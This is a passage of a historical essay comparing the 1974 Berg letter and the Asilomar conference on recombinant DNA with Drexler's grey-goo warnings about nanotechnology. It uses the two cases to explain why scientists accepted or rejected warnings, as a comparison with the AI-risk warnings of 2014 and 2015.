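We can't observe what would have happened without Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014, so the closest comparison is with earlier warnings about other technologies. Two are useful because scientists responded to them so differently. In 1974 eleven biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain genetic experiments, and they complied. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might destroy life on Earth. Less than twenty years later, the US government was spending almost a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, the field he had made famous, but none of that money funded his ideas.

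### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In his book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, one molecule at a time. He thought they could cure diseases and end pollution. He also described a disaster, later known as grey goo, in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had worried people would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks.

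At first, nanotechnology mostly interested novelists. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted at least 37 science fiction novels about it published between 1985 and 2000, but only 183 mentions of the word in the popular press in 1999.

Scientists were criticizing Drexler long before that. The historian McCray (2005) writes in *Will Small be Beautiful?* that Drexler was already attracting "vitriolic scorn" by 1991. Critics claimed that the machines he proposed would violate basic physical laws and that he was drawing attention, and possibly money, away from real laboratory work. One called the subject "nanoreligion". They objected more to his promises than to his warnings. One chemist, for example, placed nanotechnology in the "boundless optimism school of technical forecasting".

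In the late 1990s Mihail Roco, an official at the National Science Foundation, proposed a large government programme that left out Drexler's grander claims. President Clinton announced it in January 2000. That April, Wired (2000) published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the essay that Field later gave to AI experts. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and, like Musk, was a famous technologist writing outside his own field. He quoted Drexler's line about artificial bacteria that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", and thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Drexler had considered the danger manageable, but the only realistic remedy Joy saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

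Press mentions of nanotechnology rose to 423 in 2000 and passed 1,750 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz give Joy some of the credit, but the government also launched its nanotechnology programme in 2000, so Joy's effect is as hard to isolate as Musk's effect on the later interest in AI.

Joy's warning did no visible harm to nanotechnology as a whole. Supporters of the programme feared a public reaction like the one against genetically modified food, but McCray found no direct evidence that the essay influenced the debate in Congress that summer. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004.

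### Whether the image or the chemistry hurt Drexler

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had urged Congress to fund the new programme. In 2001 Smalley argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible, because the "fingers" they would need to handle atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the exchange of letters that followed.

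Drexler replied that assemblers needed no fingers, any more than enzymes do. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know work only in water, where nobody can make steel or a crystal of silicon, and that without water Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler then described something more like a factory, with conveyors that bring molecules together in exactly the right position. Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and said it would usually produce the wrong reaction.

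Smalley ended with a different complaint, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

This ending suggests that the frightening image mattered to him, and other evidence supports that reading. Drexler's first letter quotes Smalley as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the government programme should go forward. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, accused the leaders of a funding coalition of excluding his approach partly because they feared that public concern would interfere with their funding. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect something similar, though they admit they are speculating. They suggest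 that if runaway machines were possible, Joy had a strong case for stopping some research, and that scientists found stopping so unthinkable that they had to conclude the machines were impossible.

That may explain why the attacks were so persistent, but the critics may also have been sincere. Smalley wrote that reading Drexler's book in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, so he had not dismissed Drexler out of hand. The scorn of the early 1990s also came before Joy's essay and before Roco had a large budget to defend.

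In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined why Drexler's field stayed so small. He was a former director of MIRI, then working for Open Philanthropy, and chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk. He thought the doubtful feasibility of assemblers might be the whole explanation. If it wasn't, he suspected that Drexler's supporters had antagonized chemists by courting the public before doing much technical work and by speaking dismissively of chemistry. Chemists resented the attention the field received and wrongly believed that it had brought in a lot of money. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much these factors mattered, and he did not mention grey goo.

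Drexler won little support in Washington. In 2003 Congress passed a nanotechnology law that ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" but not of his proposal for molecular manufacturing, as Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) complained. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. It later reported that no federal research money had gone to his kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments the National Research Council had called for in 2006. The council's recommendation makes it harder to believe that Drexler's ideas went unfunded only because experts knew they were wrong.

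Chemists' doubts and the hype around assemblers had probably made Drexler an outsider before most people had heard of grey goo. After 2000, grey goo gave scientists who wanted to protect their budgets another reason to exclude him.

Drexler's case is also an imperfect match for AI safety because he wanted money to build the technology he was warning about. Like Altman in 2015, he argued that the danger made it urgent for the right people to build it first. Research on nanotechnology's effects on society is a closer counterpart to AI safety, and it did receive some money. The National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on it in the programme's first four years, then announced a research centre costing about $2.6 million a year. Bennett and Sarewitz read the 2003 law's provisions on society as a response to the debate that began around the time of Joy's essay. One provision covers artificial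 intelligence "which exceeds human capacity", because a single member of Congress was concerned about it. Still, officials had promised research on social effects from the start, following the example of the Human Genome Project. The $10 million was also less than 0.4% of government spending on nanotechnology in those years.

In 2004 Drexler tried to undo some of the damage. In a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he argued that factories the size of a desktop printer would be simpler and more efficient than self-copying robots, so nobody would have a reason to build a runaway replicator. Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", though he still thought the laws of physics allowed it. He now worried more about deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He complained that the Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying there was nothing to fear, then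 two sentences later reported him warning about weapons. Asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would still have described the risks but would have picked a less catchy name than "grey goo".

### The biologists' letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA joins pieces of genetic material from different organisms. Biologists usually multiply it in the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In the early 1970s a colleague warned Stanford University's Paul Berg that genes from a tumour virus might get into these bacteria and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off further experiments with his recombinant DNA, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Berg as "really shocked" that some scientists were planning the same type of experiment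 he had given up.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in July 1974, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses into DNA that bacteria can copy. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to test the dangers and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

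The Berg letter's tone was closer to that of the AI open letter of 2015 than to Musk's remark at MIT. The worst outcome it mentioned was a possible increase in cancer and other diseases. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, so they were asking for a sacrifice from themselves too. Many scientists protested, but the pause held everywhere.

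About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The organisers invited 16 journalists, whereas the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference on AI let in none. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume, with precautions to match the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the most dangerous of those allowed needed airlocks, showers and filtered air. It recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

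At the meeting, biologists also realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, which would make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They could do this because they knew their host, *E. coli*, so well. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that it was the best-understood species in the world, humans included. The NIH put these ideas into guidelines in July 1976, which required one grade of bacteria to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside. Laboratories had good reason to comply, because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

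### Backlash and regret

Careful wording did not prevent public alarm. Time's headline was "Doomsday: Tinkering with Life", and Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* had already introduced people to the idea of a runaway germ. Politicians at every level proposed controls, and at least one became law. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, called for a halt to the riskier experiments there. In early 1977 it passed an ordinance that allowed them under slightly stricter conditions than the NIH's. The National Library of Medicine overlooks this ordinance when it states that none of the proposals became law.

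This is roughly what Karnofsky feared for AI forty years later, except that it followed a sober letter from leading scientists rather than a celebrity's warning. It delayed some laboratories by several months. Everyone else could continue under the guidelines, which might not have existed without the letter.

Within a few years the dangers had proved minimal, and some of the people who had raised the alarm decided they had overdone it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but became one of the loudest critics of the rules it led to. Berg thought that early caution might have helped the technology succeed. The harmless outcome is consistent with both opinions, since nobody knows what careless experiments would have done.

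The false alarm does not seem to have damaged the credibility of Berg or his colleagues much. They had written at Asilomar that the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they thought, and the NIH's guidelines included a procedure for relaxing the rules. A scientist who asks for a temporary pause for testing can be wrong about the danger without looking foolish. That would be harder for Joy, who argued for giving up whole lines of research.

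### Five features

The table compares the two cases with AI in 2014 and 2015. Hawking's and Musk's dramatic warnings are in a separate column from the open letter.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | AI: Hawking and Musk | AI: open letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned? | Eleven leading biologists | Drexler, then Joy | A physicist and an entrepreneur | AI scientists and safety researchers, joined by celebrities |
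| Did they work in the field? | Yes | Drexler on its theory; Joy no | No | Mostly |
| Did they offer a remedy? | A short pause, then containment | Defensive machines (Drexler); giving up research (Joy) | Little beyond regulatory oversight | A list of research problems |
| Was the feared thing near? | Yes, scientists were planning the experiments | No, perhaps 20 years away | No, or at an unknown distance | Some problems were near, others distant |
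| Who controlled the money? | The NIH, which backed the precautions | Agencies that left Drexler out | Private donors for safety, companies for AI | The same |

Working in the field seems to have helped Berg, since biologists could hardly accuse him of not understanding their experiments. Smalley could accuse Drexler of not understanding chemistry, just as AI researchers could accuse Musk of not understanding AI. Russell's position was more like Berg's, and critics found him harder to dismiss.

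Having a remedy may have mattered even more, as the research on efficacy would predict, but the two cases also suggest that it matters how much the remedy requires scientists to give up. Berg asked biologists to pause for a few months and then take safety precautions. Joy's remedy would have ended some scientists' careers, which gave them a strong reason to attack his premises. By this standard, the open letter was attractive to AI researchers because it asked them to give up nothing and suggested more funding for research. Musk's call for regulation was vague enough for researchers to imagine burdensome rules.

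The warnings about genetic engineering benefited from describing a near-term danger, because researchers could test it. Biologists could check within a few years whether their altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Nobody could run such a test on a molecular assembler, so Drexler and Smalley could only argue about theoretical designs. Superintelligence could not be tested in 2014 either. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* avoided this problem by describing faults that researchers could look for in existing programs.

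AI safety differs most from both cases in where its money came from. Drexler needed support from agencies whose leading advisers opposed him. AI safety researchers didn't need LeCun's approval, because Musk and Tallinn could pay them directly. This may be why their budgets grew while famous computer scientists were still mocking the subject. Private donors aren't enough, though. Muehlhauser found that philanthropists had also largely kept Drexler's field going, and it stayed tiny. Private donors also had no way to enforce safety rules at Google, whereas the NIH could enforce them among biologists by withholding grants.

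None of this proves much. The recombinant DNA and nanotechnology cases differ to some extent on all five features, so any one of them, or any combination, could explain why scientists accepted Berg's warning and rejected Drexler's. The simplest possible explanation is that Berg's technique already worked and Drexler's assemblers did not exist. These two cases are also famous because they ended so differently, and warnings that nobody remembers might show a different pattern.

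The earlier cases are also not fully independent of what happened with AI, because people in AI safety knew this history and copied the part that had gone well. The Future of Life Institute held its next big AI conference, in January 2017, at Asilomar. The open letter may have resembled Berg's partly because its organisers had already decided that sober letters work. A more informative comparison would be a case in which famous outsiders raised the alarm in lurid terms and the specialists had an easy remedy ready, because it would separate the effect of the language from the effect of having no remedy.
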